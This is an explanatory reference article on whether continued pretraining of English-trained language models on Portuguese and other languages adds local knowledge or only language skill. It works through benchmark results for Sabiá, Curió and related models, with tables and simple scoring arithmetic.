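# Continued pretraining of English-trained language models on one other language: does it add knowledge or only linguistic competence?

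## What continued pretraining is, and the two things it could add

Continued pretraining is the further training of an existing language model on new raw text. Developers use it to adapt a model trained mostly on English to one other language, the target language, and the model's scores on tests in that language usually go up. The higher scores could mean that the model has become better at reading and writing the language, that it has learned facts about the places where people speak it, or both. The dispute is mostly about how much each contributes. This matters in practice because someone who wants help with Brazilian law, for example, would like to know whether training on more Portuguese text teaches the model about the law or only improves its Portuguese.

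### Pretraining, and more of it

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It works on tokens, which are often words or parts of words (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023, *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*). During pretraining, the network receives a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, and at each position it gives a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. Nobody labels the text or sets the model any particular task.

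Continued pretraining resumes a model's pretraining on different text. The basic form, described in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025), trains all the parameters of an existing model, the base model, on next-token prediction over a corpus in the target language. Developers rarely do exactly that. Most mix in some English or limit how far the parameters can change, so that the model keeps its earlier abilities.

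The new text is usually small compared with the original training data. In *Sabiá*, Pires, Abonizio and colleagues (2023) started with LLaMA, Meta's family of openly released models. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version, which had already been trained on 1 trillion tokens, on 10.4 billion tokens of Portuguese, about 1% more, for roughly 9,000 US dollars of computing.

Continued pretraining does not separate learning a language from learning facts. Take the Portuguese sentence "Brasília foi inaugurada em 1960" (Brasília was inaugurated in 1960). A model needs grammar to predict the feminine ending of "inaugurada" and knowledge of Brazilian history to predict "1960", and training rewards both in the same way. Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, also combines the two. A perplexity of 3 means that the model predicts about as well as if it were choosing evenly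 among three tokens at every step. After Elhady and colleagues continued the pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Basque with some English, its perplexity on unseen Basque text fell from 23.64 to 3.35. This large drop does not show how much the model learned about Basque grammar and how much about the Basque Country.

### What an "English-trained" model has already seen

The label "English-trained" is loose. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran an automatic language identifier over six corpora that developers had treated as English. They estimated that each contained between 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens. The identifier made mistakes. When they checked 200 flagged lines from a corpus of stories by hand, 55 were in English. Still, the small amounts of other languages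 affected RoBERTa, a 2019 English model with 0.78% non-English training data, which did better in a language the more of that language its corpus contained. Blevins and Zettlemoyer concluded that no model pretrained at scale is truly monolingual.

Developers of later models seldom publish the language mix. Llama 2 is an exception, and *MEXA* (2024) reproduces part of its table, which lists 89.70% English, 27 languages above 0.005%, and a large "unknown" share that is partly program code. *BRoverbs* (Almeida, Bonás and Santos, 2025) gives 0.09% for Portuguese. Elhady and colleagues give 0.03% for Indonesian and less than 0.005% each for Basque and Arabic. If these percentages hold for tokens, Llama 2's 2 trillion tokens of training data included about 1.8 billion in Portuguese and fewer than 100 million in Basque. The first LLaMA, from which Sabiá started, was also trained on some Portuguese,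 which was one of the 20 languages in its Wikipedia portion, as *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) notes.

Researchers can estimate the mix of languages in a model's training data when its developers don't disclose it. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, had each model generate 100,000 random sequences and counted the languages, assuming this output resembles the model's training data. They estimated 92.3% English and 1.8% Japanese for Llama 3.1, whereas a sample of Common Crawl, a public web crawl, was 43.0% English. They checked the method on Llama 2, whose true mix is public, and the estimated and true rankings of languages agreed well (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80, where 1 means the same order). This check supports the method's rankings more than its exact percentages.

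Models differ greatly in how much of the target language they were trained on before continued pretraining. The Basque corpus that Elhady and colleagues used has 4.7 billion tokens, more than forty times the amount of Basque in Llama 2's original training data. Llama 3.1 had already been trained on 274 billion tokens of Japanese, by Takase and Honda's estimate, before the developers of Swallow, a Japanese adaptation, added 210 billion more. Because Llama 2 started with so much less exposure to its target language, anyone applying a result from one case to the other should note the difference.

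### Linguistic competence and local knowledge

Linguistic competence here means the ability to understand and produce the target language, including its vocabulary, syntax and idiom. Local knowledge means facts about the history, geography, institutions and culture of the places where people speak it. A model could have either without the other. It might write faultless Basque but be unable to name the province where the village of Atxondo is, or it might have learned the province from English text but fail to understand the question in Basque.

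Mahowald and colleagues make a similar distinction between "formal" competence, which covers the rules and patterns of a language, and "functional" competence, which covers its use in the world and draws on world knowledge, among other things. Their evidence comes from people who have lost nearly all language to brain damage but can still play chess, do arithmetic and use what they know about the world. A language model is different because it learns its facts and its grammar from the same sentences, so experiments are needed to show whether the two are separate inside it.

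Word meaning is hard to classify as either linguistic competence or knowledge. Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words as formal competence and general conceptual knowledge as functional competence. This division works for "table" but much less well for "bertsolarism", the Basque art of improvised sung verse, because anyone who knows that word already knows something about Basque culture. Names and slang raise the same problem. One of the Portuguese tests that Pires and colleagues used involves identifying the sentiment of tweets full of slang and references to Brazilian popular culture.

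Proverbs may be the hardest case to classify. In *BRoverbs*, the model sees a Brazilian proverb and picks the one of five short stories that fits it, or sees a story and picks the proverb. For "O que vem fácil, vai fácil" (what comes easily goes easily), the right story is about a man who wins a large sum gambling, spends it on parties and travel, and is in debt within months. A model could choose that story from the literal meaning of the words alone. Some other proverbs, such as the one about not judging a book by its cover, are just as familiar in English, so a model with good Portuguese and no knowledge of Brazil could match them too. A gain on such a test therefore can't be confidently attributed to either linguistic competence or knowledge of Brazil.

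### How researchers test for them

Most of the studies use few-shot testing, which Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) defined in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new question, and the model's parameters do not change. With one example the test is one-shot, and with only an instruction it is zero-shot. Few-shot testing suits freshly pretrained models, which have had no practice in following instructions. But the scores also depend on an ability that is neither language nor local knowledge. As Elhady and colleagues point out, a model has to infer the format of the task from the examples before its knowledge can affect its score, and continued pretraining can damage that ability.

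Native tests are written in the target language, like the ENEM, Brazil's national university entrance exam, while translated tests were first written in English. Translation is the cheap way to cover many skills, and *PoETa v2* (Almeida, Pires and colleagues, 2025), a Portuguese test collection, has 32 translated tasks and 12 native ones. Translated questions can keep their American content. Pires and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no question on whether the PO box comes before the street address, which is still about American mail when asked in Portuguese.

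Native tests do not always test local knowledge. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, labelled the questions in a set of native Nordic and Baltic tests by whether they need cultural or regional knowledge. The share that did ranged from 14.3% in a collection of Swedish university entrance and professional licensing exams to 97.8% in a quiz on Swedish people and events. Translated tests can also require local knowledge. Of the questions that Thellmann and colleagues drew from MMLU, a widely used exam collection, 27.8% were culturally sensitive, and Takase and Honda mention US history and US law among MMLU's subjects. This local knowledge is American, so an English-trained model is likely to have it.

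Translated questions can also keep traces of English phrasing that make them easier for such a model. The effect seems to be small. Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, compared three OpenAI models on English questions and on the same questions translated into Chinese and back. The models scored 2.2 points higher on average with the original wording (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 4.4), and translation errors may explain some of that difference.

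A parallel test has the same questions in both languages. *BertaQA* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,756 trivia questions originally in Basque, which professionals translated into English. Some are local (where was the Basque pelota champion Julian Retegi born?) and others are global (who wrote the soundtrack for the James Bond series?). Other papers call these "culture-specific" and "culture-agnostic" questions. The translators discarded questions that depend on knowing Basque itself, such as those on onomatopoeia, which removes part of the blur described above.

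### Putting scores on one scale

Averages over different tests mislead, because guessing earns more on some than on others. Researchers working on Portuguese therefore use the Normalized Preferred Metric, or NPM, which sets random guessing at 0 and a perfect result at 100. For each test,

NPM = 100 × (score − random score) / (maximum score − random score),

and the figure for a collection is the mean over its tests. A model that gets 60% on a five-choice exam, where guessing gives 20%, has an NPM of 100 × 40/80 = 50. The same 60% on a yes-or-no test is an NPM of only 20. Gains stretch in the same way: one extra percentage point of accuracy is worth 1.25 NPM points on the five-choice exam and 2 on the yes-or-no test. NPM corrects for guessing and for nothing else. A hard test and an easy one still go into the mean as equals.

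### Why one score cannot settle the question

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, argue that raw accuracy mixes a model's command of a language with its access to knowledge through that language. A little arithmetic shows how; the illustration is this reference's own and comes from none of the studies. Let *c* be the chance that the model understands a question, *k* the chance that it knows the answer, and *m* the number of choices. If it both understands and knows, it answers correctly. Otherwise it guesses. Its expected score is then

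*ck* + (1 − *ck*)/*m*.

Suppose there are three choices, and that a base model knows the answers to 90% of global questions and 40% of local ones.

| Change | Questions | Score before | Score after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension *c* rises from 0.6 to 0.9 | Global (*k* = 0.9) | 69.3% | 87.3% | 18 |
| Comprehension *c* rises from 0.6 to 0.9 | Local (*k* = 0.4) | 49.3% | 57.3% | 8 |
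| Local knowledge *k* rises from 0.4 to 0.7, *c* stays at 0.6 | Local | 49.3% | 61.3% | 12 |
| Local knowledge *k* rises from 0.4 to 0.7, *c* stays at 0.6 | Global (*k* = 0.9) | 69.3% | 69.3% | 0 |

On the NPM scale the guessing term drops out and the score is 100 × *ck*, so one test measures only the product of *c* and *k*. An NPM of 36 on the local questions could come from a model with *c* = 0.9 and *k* = 0.4 or from one with *c* = 0.6 and *k* = 0.6. If both models started from *c* = 0.6 and *k* = 0.4, the first has learned only language and the second only facts.

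Testing both global and local questions helps separate new knowledge from better comprehension. Better comprehension raises scores in proportion to *k*, so on its own it should help most where the model already has the knowledge. For an English-trained model, that means global questions and most translated tests. If scores rise more on local questions, new local knowledge is the likely explanation. Pires and colleagues found larger gains on native Portuguese tests than on translated ones, and this result drew attention to whether continued pretraining adds knowledge.

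The illustration treats understanding as all or nothing, though a model that partly understands a question can often rule out a choice. It ignores the few-shot format. It assumes that *k* is the same whichever language the question is in, while Zhang and colleagues suspect that some facts are easier to reach through one language than another. It also assumes that *c* and *k* are independent, so that a model is no more likely to understand a question when it knows the answer.

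The assumption most likely to cause trouble is that *c* is the same for both kinds of question. Local questions may well use rarer words. Suppose comprehension starts at 0.3 for local questions and 0.8 for global ones, and continued pretraining lifts both to 0.9 without adding a single fact. Local scores then rise by 16 points and global scores by 6, which looks just like new local knowledge. This could happen on real tests. In the collection that Pires and colleagues used, the native ENEM questions average well over 1,000 characters, while several of the translated tests consist of single sentences of under 100 characters. A model with weak Portuguese has more chances to misread a longer question, so it has more to gain there from better Portuguese.

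## Scores on native and translated tests

Pires and colleagues drew attention to local knowledge with the Sabiá experiment, which compared gains on native Portuguese tests with gains on translated ones. The models date from 2023, and newer ones have since passed them. On *PoETa v2*, Almeida and colleagues measured an NPM of 32.4 for Sabiá-7B and 53.5 for Llama 3.1 8B, which had no Portuguese adaptation. The experiment is still worth examining in detail because developers who adapt a model usually have the same kind of evidence, with scores on native and translated tests from before and after adaptation.

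### The Sabiá experiment

Pires and colleagues continued pretraining GPT-J and the LLaMA models with 7 billion and 65 billion parameters on Portuguese text. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, had been pretrained on 400 billion tokens, 97.4% of them English. The Portuguese text came from ClueWeb 2022, a large collection of web pages. After they removed low-quality pages, between 7.3 and 7.8 billion tokens remained, depending on how each model splits words. They trained GPT-J on this text once, which added 2% to its original training. They trained the LLaMA models on it about one and a half times, which gives the 10.4 billion tokens mentioned earlier. The adapted models are called Sabiá-J, Sabiá-7B and Sabiá-65B.

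The models were scored on the 14 Portuguese tests in the first version of the Poeta collection, seven classed as native and seven as translated. Each prompt held as many solved examples as would fit in 2,048 tokens, which meant 40 for short trivia questions but one for a long exam question. The scores below are mean NPM over each group of seven.

| Base model → adapted model | Native tests | Gain | Translated tests | Gain |
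|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J → Sabiá-J | 10.2 → 25.0 | 14.8 | 33.9 → 43.1 | 9.2 |
| LLaMA-7B → Sabiá-7B | 20.2 → 43.4 | 23.2 | 45.8 → 53.6 | 7.8 |
| LLaMA-65B → Sabiá-65B | 59.1 → 69.2 | 10.1 | 68.4 → 69.6 | 1.2 |

Scores rose more on native tests than on translated ones in all three cases, and at 65 billion parameters nearly all of the improvement came from the native tests. Sabiá-7B did slightly worse than its base model in English, where NPM fell from 50.1 to 49.0. Its better Portuguese scores therefore don't seem to come from a general gain in ability, which should have raised its English scores too.

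### The argument from translated tests

Pires and colleagues attribute the pattern to where the questions come from. The translated tests were originally written in English, so a model that has read a trillion tokens of mostly English text already has the facts needed to answer them, and a few billion tokens of Portuguese are unlikely to add any. They give the PO box question mentioned earlier as an example, since a Portuguese corpus would contain hardly anything new about American addresses. Native tests ask about Brazil, which English text covers less well. The researchers conclude that the extra training mainly added knowledge about a particular culture and did not just improve the model's Portuguese.

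In terms of the earlier arithmetic, the argument assumes that *k* is already high on translated tests and does not change. A gain on those tests would then measure only comprehension, *c*, and any further gain on native tests would measure new local knowledge. This works only if the native tests depend on local facts and scores on the translated tests can rise when the model's Portuguese improves. The contents of the 14 tests suggest that both conditions hold only in part.

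### What the native tests ask

The table lists scores on the seven native tests before and after continued pretraining. The scores are accuracy for the three exams, F1 (a measure that balances missed answers against wrong ones) for entailment, reading and tweets, and a correlation times 100 for sentence similarity.

| Test | Task | Items | LLaMA-7B → Sabiá-7B | LLaMA-65B → Sabiá-65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
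| ENEM Challenge | National entrance exam, 2009–2017 | 916 | 29.0 → 60.6 | 75.0 → 90.4 |
| ENEM 2022 | The same exam, 2022 | 118 | 23.7 → 60.2 | 62.7 → 72.0 |
| BLUEX | Entrance exam of one university | 178 | 32.0 → 47.8 | 53.9 → 57.9 |
| TweetSentBR | Sentiment of tweets about television | 2,010 | 44.2 → 67.2 | 68.1 → 72.9 |
| ASSIN 2 entailment | Does one sentence follow from another? | 2,448 | 56.8 → 64.9 | 75.0 → 88.1 |
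| ASSIN 2 similarity | How close in meaning are two sentences? | 2,448 | 7.4 → 13.6 | 62.9 → 63.3 |
| FaQuAD | Find the answer in a passage | 63 | 77.4 → 77.4 | 87.3 → 88.5 |

Exam scores rose a great deal, especially at 7 billion parameters, where the base model had scored close to chance. On the NPM scale, the exams account for about two-thirds of the gain on native tests at that size and about half at 65 billion. The web text might have contained exam questions with their answers, but Pires and colleagues could rule this out for the 2022 ENEM, because their text dates from February 2022 or earlier and Brazil held that exam in November.

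Leakage remains a concern for the older exams because Brazil publishes past papers with solutions. At 65 billion parameters, scores rose 15 points on the 2009–2017 questions and 9 points on the 2022 ones. Leakage could explain that difference, but so could the choice of questions, since the older set leaves out those that need mathematics or chemical notation and the 2022 set keeps them. At 7 billion parameters, scores rose more on the 2022 exam than on the older ones, which counts against leakage as the main explanation at that size.

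Four of the seven native tests are not tests of facts. FaQuAD asks about Brazilian universities, but it supplies a passage that contains the answer. The 7-billion model's score on it did not change, which suggests that LLaMA-7B could already find answers in a Portuguese paragraph. This slightly favours the knowledge explanation, although 63 questions are too few to rely on. Tweets mix slang with popular culture, so results on them can't be assigned to either explanation.

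ASSIN 2 supplies both the entailment and the similarity scores. In one of its pairs, the model must decide whether "a monkey is teasing a dog at the zoo" implies that a dog is being teased by a monkey at the zoo, and knowledge of Brazil does not help with that. The sentences are not really native either. *Organizing the ASSIN 2 Shared Task* (Real, Fonseca and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2020) describes the test as a translation and manual adaptation of SICK, an English collection based on picture captions, with some new pairs added.

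Classing ASSIN 2 as translated strengthens the contrast that Pires and colleagues reported between native and translated tests for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, but weakens it for the 65-billion one. At 7 billion, the native gain rises from 23.2 to 28.0 NPM points, against about 8.5 for the enlarged translated group. At 65 billion, the native gain falls from 10.1 to 8.9 and the translated gain rises from 1.2 to 3.9. ASSIN 2's entailment test alone had supplied more than a third of the native gain at that size. The native gain at 65 billion is still larger than the translated gain, but by much less than in the original table, where the contrast looked clearest at that size.

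### How much the exams depend on Brazil

The argument depends mostly on the exams. Much of the ENEM does not require the extensive knowledge of Brazil's history, geography and literature that Pires and colleagues say it does. In *University Entrance Exam as a Guiding Test for Artificial Intelligence*, Silveira and Mauá labelled 510 humanities and language questions from the 2010–2015 exams by what a candidate needs to answer them. They tagged 391 as needing comprehension of the text in the question and 209 as needing encyclopedic knowledge, with many needing both. Text comprehension was the only tag for 240 questions, and encyclopedic knowledge was the only tag for 61.

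A question can also be about Brazil without testing knowledge of Brazil. One example gives two opposing statements on Brazilian land reform and asks what each author associates the reform with. A careful reader from any country could answer it from the statements alone. Another question, about the Spanish protest camps of 2011, does need outside knowledge, but of Spain.

The 2022 exam is similar. Nunes, Primi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Models on Brazilian University Admission Exams*, prepared the 118 questions that Pires and colleagues later used. Of these, 33 are on languages, 37 on the human sciences, 26 on the natural sciences and 22 on mathematics. The three worked examples in Nunes and colleagues' paper ask about figures of speech in a newspaper-style column on impatience in love, about Hannah Arendt's view of language, and about which of five swimming pools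 needs the least tiling.

The university exams allow a more direct check. *BLUEX* (Almeida, Laitz and colleagues, 2023) collects questions from the entrance exams of two leading Brazilian universities, Unicamp and USP, and marks those that involve knowledge specific to Brazil. Only 89 of the 638 questions without images are marked. The paper reports the accuracy of both LLaMA models and both Sabiá models on all 638, a larger set than the 178 Unicamp questions in Poeta, and on the 89 alone. The accuracy on the other 549 can be calculated from these two figures.

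| Model | 89 questions that need Brazilian knowledge | Other 549 questions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 24.7% | 25.7% |
| Sabiá-7B | 55.1% | 45.2% |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.2% | 52.5% |
| Sabiá-65B | 77.5% | 60.8% |

Accuracy rose more on the Brazilian questions than on the others at both model sizes, by 30 points against 19 for the smaller model and by 12 against 8 for the larger. Almeida, Laitz and colleagues take this as a sign that the extra pretraining added regional knowledge. The direction of the differences fits that interpretation, but with 89 questions they could be due to chance. A rough calculation that treats the answers as independent puts the 11-point difference for the smaller model at about one and a half standard errors, and the 4-point difference for the larger model at well under one.

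The other 549 questions are more informative. Sabiá-7B answered 134 more questions correctly than LLaMA-7B, and 107 of them needed no Brazilian knowledge. The larger model gained 57, of which 46 needed none. So about four-fifths of the improvement on a native Brazilian exam came from questions that Brazilian facts don't help with. Better comprehension is the natural explanation, though the models may also have learned some general school knowledge from Portuguese web pages, or become better at the exam format, which a single worked example does little to teach. Neither Sabiá model improved at mathematics, and both stayed close to chance on the 188 questions that need mathematical reasoning.

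LLaMA-65B had also scored higher on the Brazilian questions than on the others before any further training. Either its pretraining text already covered much of what Brazilian schools teach about Brazil, or these questions are easier. GPT-4 scored higher on them too, so they are probably somewhat easier. Either way, an English-trained model can answer some native questions without further training.

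### What the translated tests ask

The PO box question is a flawed example because it comes from BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions, each paired with a Wikipedia paragraph that contains the answer. The model can infer the answer from the Portuguese paragraph without knowing anything about American mail.

Most of the other translated tests also require little specific knowledge. In AG News the model identifies the topic of a news item, in IMDB and SST2 the sentiment of film reviews, and in MASSIVE the kind of request someone is making to a voice assistant. In WSC, the Winograd Schema Challenge, it identifies what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, which takes some common sense. Only MKQA, a set of trivia questions that people had typed into a search engine, requires facts with no passage to consult. English training had already supplied the knowledge that the baseline models needed for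 the other tests, but they needed so little that this does not explain much about their scores.

The argument is stronger if it relies on tests that require little beyond reading, since these are reasonable tests of comprehension. If LLaMA-65B gained almost nothing on them, its Portuguese was probably good enough already, and its gain on the native tests must have come mostly from something else. But these tests use film reviews and news items, which are easy to read. A model could judge the tone of a review correctly and still misunderstand an exam question of about the same length, where the answer can depend on one detail.

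The larger model may also have had little room to improve on the translated tests. It already scored 95.0% on IMDB and 94.3% on SST2, and after the Portuguese training these scores fell slightly, to 92.8% and 93.4%, contrary to the claim by Pires and colleagues that all the tests improved. Other translated tests left plenty of room, but scores rose only from 48.3 to 49.5 on MKQA, from 73.1 to 76.0 on BoolQ and from 71.6 to 74.7 on WSC. GPT-4, the best model they tested, had a translated NPM of 82.5, about 14 points above LLaMA-65B, and Sabiá-65B gained 1.2 of those points. On native tests GPT-4 was about 20 points ahead, and Sabiá-65B gained 10.1. A ceiling can therefore explain some, but not most, of the difference between native and translated gains at 65 billion parameters.

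In this experiment, the MKQA result comes closest to directly testing the original claim. The questions come from English-language searches, and the model has to recall the answers. As Pires and colleagues would predict, training on 10 billion tokens of Portuguese made little difference to the score, which was under 50. This is one test at one size, though, and a fuller comparison would need native trivia in the same format.

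Translated scores rose for the smaller models, by 9.2 points for GPT-J and 7.8 for LLaMA-7B, so part of their gain must be better comprehension. The conclusion that most of the benefit is knowledge fits the larger LLaMA better than GPT-J, whose translated gain was more than 60% as large as its native gain. Base models that start with weaker Portuguese probably have more to gain from learning the language itself. Scores also varied with the worked examples in the prompt. Pires and colleagues tried four ways of choosing them for Sabiá-7B, and its overall NPM ranged from 45.3 to 52.3. They didn't repeat this with the base model, so it is hard to know how much LLaMA-7B's 7.8-point gain depends on the choice of examples.

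### A model trained on Spanish

Pires and colleagues also tested BERTIN-GPT, which other researchers had made by continuing GPT-J's pretraining on Spanish. They remarked only that it scored slightly higher than GPT-J overall, but it did better on the translated tests and worse on the native ones. It scored 42.5 on the translated tests, against 33.9 for GPT-J and 43.1 for Sabiá-J. On the native tests it scored 5.8, against 10.2 for GPT-J and 25.0 for Sabiá-J.

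Training on a closely related language produced nearly all of Sabiá-J's gain on translated tests but none of its gain on native ones. This is roughly what one would expect if scores on translated tests depend mostly on competence in Portuguese or a similar language, and scores on native tests depend on exposure to Brazilian text. BERTIN-GPT's trouble producing answers in Portuguese weakens the comparison in two ways. Because of it, Pires and colleagues scored the model by which of the permitted answers it assigned the highest probability. That method doesn't require a model to write an answer in the right form, so it may have inflated BERTIN-GPT's scores on the translated tests, most of which are classification. The trouble also suggests that the model's Portuguese was poor, which could explain its low native score even if knowledge of Brazil played no part.

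### Translated exams carry American knowledge

Developers rely on translated exam collections more often than on film reviews, and the claim by Pires and colleagues that the English training text already contains the knowledge is stronger for these exams. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had annotators review 2,850 questions from the MMLU exam collection, 50 from each of its 57 subjects, with at least three people reviewing each question. They counted a question as culturally sensitive if answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect, and 28% of the sample met this definition.

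That knowledge is mostly Western, and much of it is American. Of the culture labels, 86.5% were Western and 1.3% Latin American, and 73.9% of the questions with a Western label required knowledge about the United States. Of the region labels, 64.5% were North America and 20.4% Europe. One subject, on moral scenarios, requires judgments by the moral standards of the United States. A Brazilian developer who tests an adapted model on translated MMLU would learn almost nothing about whether it knows more about Brazil.

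The other 72% of the questions need no such knowledge, and the argument is less certain for them. Only about 3% of the science and mathematics questions were culturally sensitive, against 68% in the humanities. A Portuguese corpus is unlikely to add anything on US history, but it contains chemistry and biology, and a model could in principle learn some of those subjects from it. The effect is probably small, because the corpus added only 1% to the text the model had already read. Still, a gain on translated MMLU is not purely a gain in comprehension, and researchers who use the labels from *Global MMLU* to estimate proficiency have to allow for this.

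Singh and colleagues also show that the mix of subjects can easily distort a comparison between groups of questions. They tested 14 models on the annotated questions in many languages, and on average the models scored higher on the culturally sensitive questions than on the others. They attribute this to subject, since the culturally sensitive questions come mostly from the humanities and social sciences, where models do better, while the rest include more science and medicine. On a smaller set with 200 questions of each kind per language, the order reversed. The native and translated groups in Poeta differ in subject, length and format, and nobody balanced them.

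Cultural content also affects how models rank. In Portuguese, the 14 models ranked in the same order on the culturally neutral questions as on the full annotated sample, but in a different order on the culturally sensitive ones. On average across all the languages, 5.7 models changed rank on the sensitive questions and 3.4 on the neutral ones. A developer who compares two adapted models by their translated MMLU scores may be selecting partly for recall of facts about American institutions.

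These problems affect a large part of the evidence on languages other than English. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) reports that 56% of the material in 51 multilingual test collections is translated, counting each test in each language separately. Lin and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Wu and colleagues in which scores on translated tests had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the judgments of local people, compared with 0.68 for scores on native tests.

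Thellmann and colleagues compared seven pairs of native and translated tests to see whether both lead to the same conclusions about models after controlling for general model strength. Translated tests were good substitutes where both covered school material that most countries share, and less reliable where the native test required local knowledge. Translated scores are therefore useful for tracking a model's general abilities in a new language, but a flat score on them, like Sabiá-65B's, is weak evidence about whether the model has learned anything about the country.

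## The same tasks in English and in the target language

Unlike native tests, translated tests have English originals, so researchers can give a model the same questions in both languages. If the model answers correctly in English and fails in Portuguese, it already has the knowledge and reasoning the task needs but lacks the language. If continued pretraining then closes the gap, the gain is in linguistic competence.

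Arithmetic gives the clearest comparison between languages, because a sum has the same answer in all of them. Takase and Honda tested models on MGSM, a set of school maths problems translated from English into several languages, and found scores about 10 points lower in Russian than in English. Russian is the second most common language in Common Crawl, so such gaps also occur in languages with plenty of text on the web.

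In the earlier notation, a model's NPM in Portuguese is 100 × *ck*. Its NPM on the English version is 100 × *ek*, where *e* is the chance that it understands the question in English. Dividing the Portuguese score by the English score cancels *k* and leaves *c*/*e*, the model's comprehension of Portuguese relative to English. This again assumes that *k* is the same in both languages. Translation errors can lower the Portuguese score, and the English score can be too high if the model's training text contained the English test questions.

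### Three Portuguese adaptations

Almeida and colleagues made this comparison for more than 20 models in *PoETa v2*, published in November 2025. The paper counts 12 of the benchmark's 44 tasks as native, though its task list marks 15. Thirteen of the translated tasks come from BIG-Bench, a large collection of English tests, and the researchers ran these in English too. These 13 tasks, none of which is about Brazil, include judging whether a syllogism is valid, matching a line of code to its description, and naming the capital of Belgium.

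Three of the models are Portuguese adaptations with a known base model. Sabiá-7B was further trained on 10 billion tokens of Portuguese. Curió 7B is Llama 2 7B further trained on 100 billion tokens of Portuguese web text. Curió 1.1B started from TinyLlama, a small open model trained on 1 trillion tokens of English, and was also further trained on about 100 billion tokens of Portuguese (the paper gives 150 billion in one place). The table shows mean NPM on the BIG-Bench tasks before and after continued pretraining.

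| Base model → adapted model | In Portuguese | In English | Portuguese score as a share of English score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B → Sabiá-7B | 14.0 → 26.3 | 27.3 → 28.3 | 51% → 93% |
| Llama 2 7B → Curió 7B | 29.3 → 30.9 | 29.7 → 27.2 | 99% → 114% |
| TinyLlama → Curió 1.1B | 5.6 → 12.9 | 15.2 → 18.2 | 37% → 71% |

Sabiá is a clear example. LLaMA-7B initially did these tasks about half as well in Portuguese as in English, and after continued pretraining the two scores were nearly equal. The English score rose by only one point, so the Portuguese text did not make the model much better at the tasks themselves. Nearly all of the 12-point gain in Portuguese is therefore linguistic competence.

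A shrinking gap between English and Portuguese scores is evidence of better Portuguese only when the Portuguese score rises. Llama 2 7B had almost no gap. Curió 7B scored higher in Portuguese than in English, mostly because its English score fell by 2.5 points while its Portuguese score rose by 1.6. It was trained on ten times as much Portuguese text as Sabiá, with no English mixed in.

TinyLlama improved by 7.3 points in Portuguese and 3.0 in English, so some of its Portuguese gain may be a general improvement. Longer training alone can't explain the gain, though. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025), Curió 1.1B did significantly better on Portuguese tests than a version of TinyLlama trained on another trillion tokens of English, ten times as much new text as Curió received. In the same paper, a model of the same design trained from scratch on 120 billion tokens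 of Portuguese alone scored 11.7, against 27.1 for Curió on the same tests, so most of what Curió could do in Portuguese depended on its earlier English training.

Sabiá started from LLaMA-7B, whose 13.3-point gap between English and Portuguese is the largest of any model in *PoETa v2*, where the average gap is 3.5. Llama 3.1 8B scored 52.8 in English and 50.2 in Portuguese without any adaptation. Some of the remaining gaps may have causes other than language. Qwen 3 14B, a Chinese model, scored 74.2 in English and 64.7 in Portuguese, and Almeida and colleagues suggest that its training data may have been contaminated with test questions.

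### Gains by category

*PoETa v2* also reports gains by category for the same three pairs, but in Portuguese only and over all the tasks. The figures in brackets in the table below are the Curió models' scores after training, taken from *Curió-Edu 7B* (Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini, 2025), a study of how to choose the training text. A task can belong to more than one category.

| Category | Tasks | LLaMA-7B → Sabiá-7B | Llama 2 7B → Curió 7B | TinyLlama → Curió 1.1B |
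|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 11 | +19.42 | +10.94 (36.3) | −1.78 (9.9) |
| Common sense | 11 | +15.95 | +8.16 (35.7) | +7.17 (13.2) |
| Reasoning | 10 | +8.80 | +4.22 (21.0) | +15.86 (9.3) |
| General knowledge | 3 | +7.47 | +2.29 (37.6) | −8.37 (19.3) |
| Mathematics | 4 | +19.15 | −2.56 (10.5) | +5.76 (5.0) |
| Code | 2 | +19.15 | −2.82 (41.0) | −6.84 (8.3) |

Sabiá's gains for mathematics and code are identical to two decimal places. The two categories share no task, so one of the figures is probably a copying error. The mathematics figure looks less plausible. Curió 7B's final score and its loss imply that Llama 2 7B scored about 13 in mathematics. A gain of 19 would put Sabiá, an older and generally weaker model, well above that unless LLaMA-7B had started below chance. Such a gain would also conflict with the BLUEX exams, where neither Sabiá model improved at mathematics. Sabiá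 gained at least 7 points in every other category.

Curió 7B's gains were much more concentrated. It gained most on the Brazilian tasks, a fair amount on common sense, and very little on general knowledge, where all three tests are translated. It lost slightly on mathematics and code, as one would expect if the extra Portuguese crowded out some of what it had learned before.

If each reported figure is a plain average over its tasks, the 11 Brazilian tasks account for about 39% of Sabiá's total gain on *PoETa v2* and about 52% of Curió 7B's. On the other 33 tasks, Sabiá gained about 10.2 points on average and Curió 7B about 3.4. The average gain on the Brazilian tasks was larger by 9.2 points for Sabiá and 7.5 for Curió 7B. The gain on the other tasks was two-thirds smaller for Curió 7B than for Sabiá, while the extra gain on Brazilian tasks was roughly the same size.

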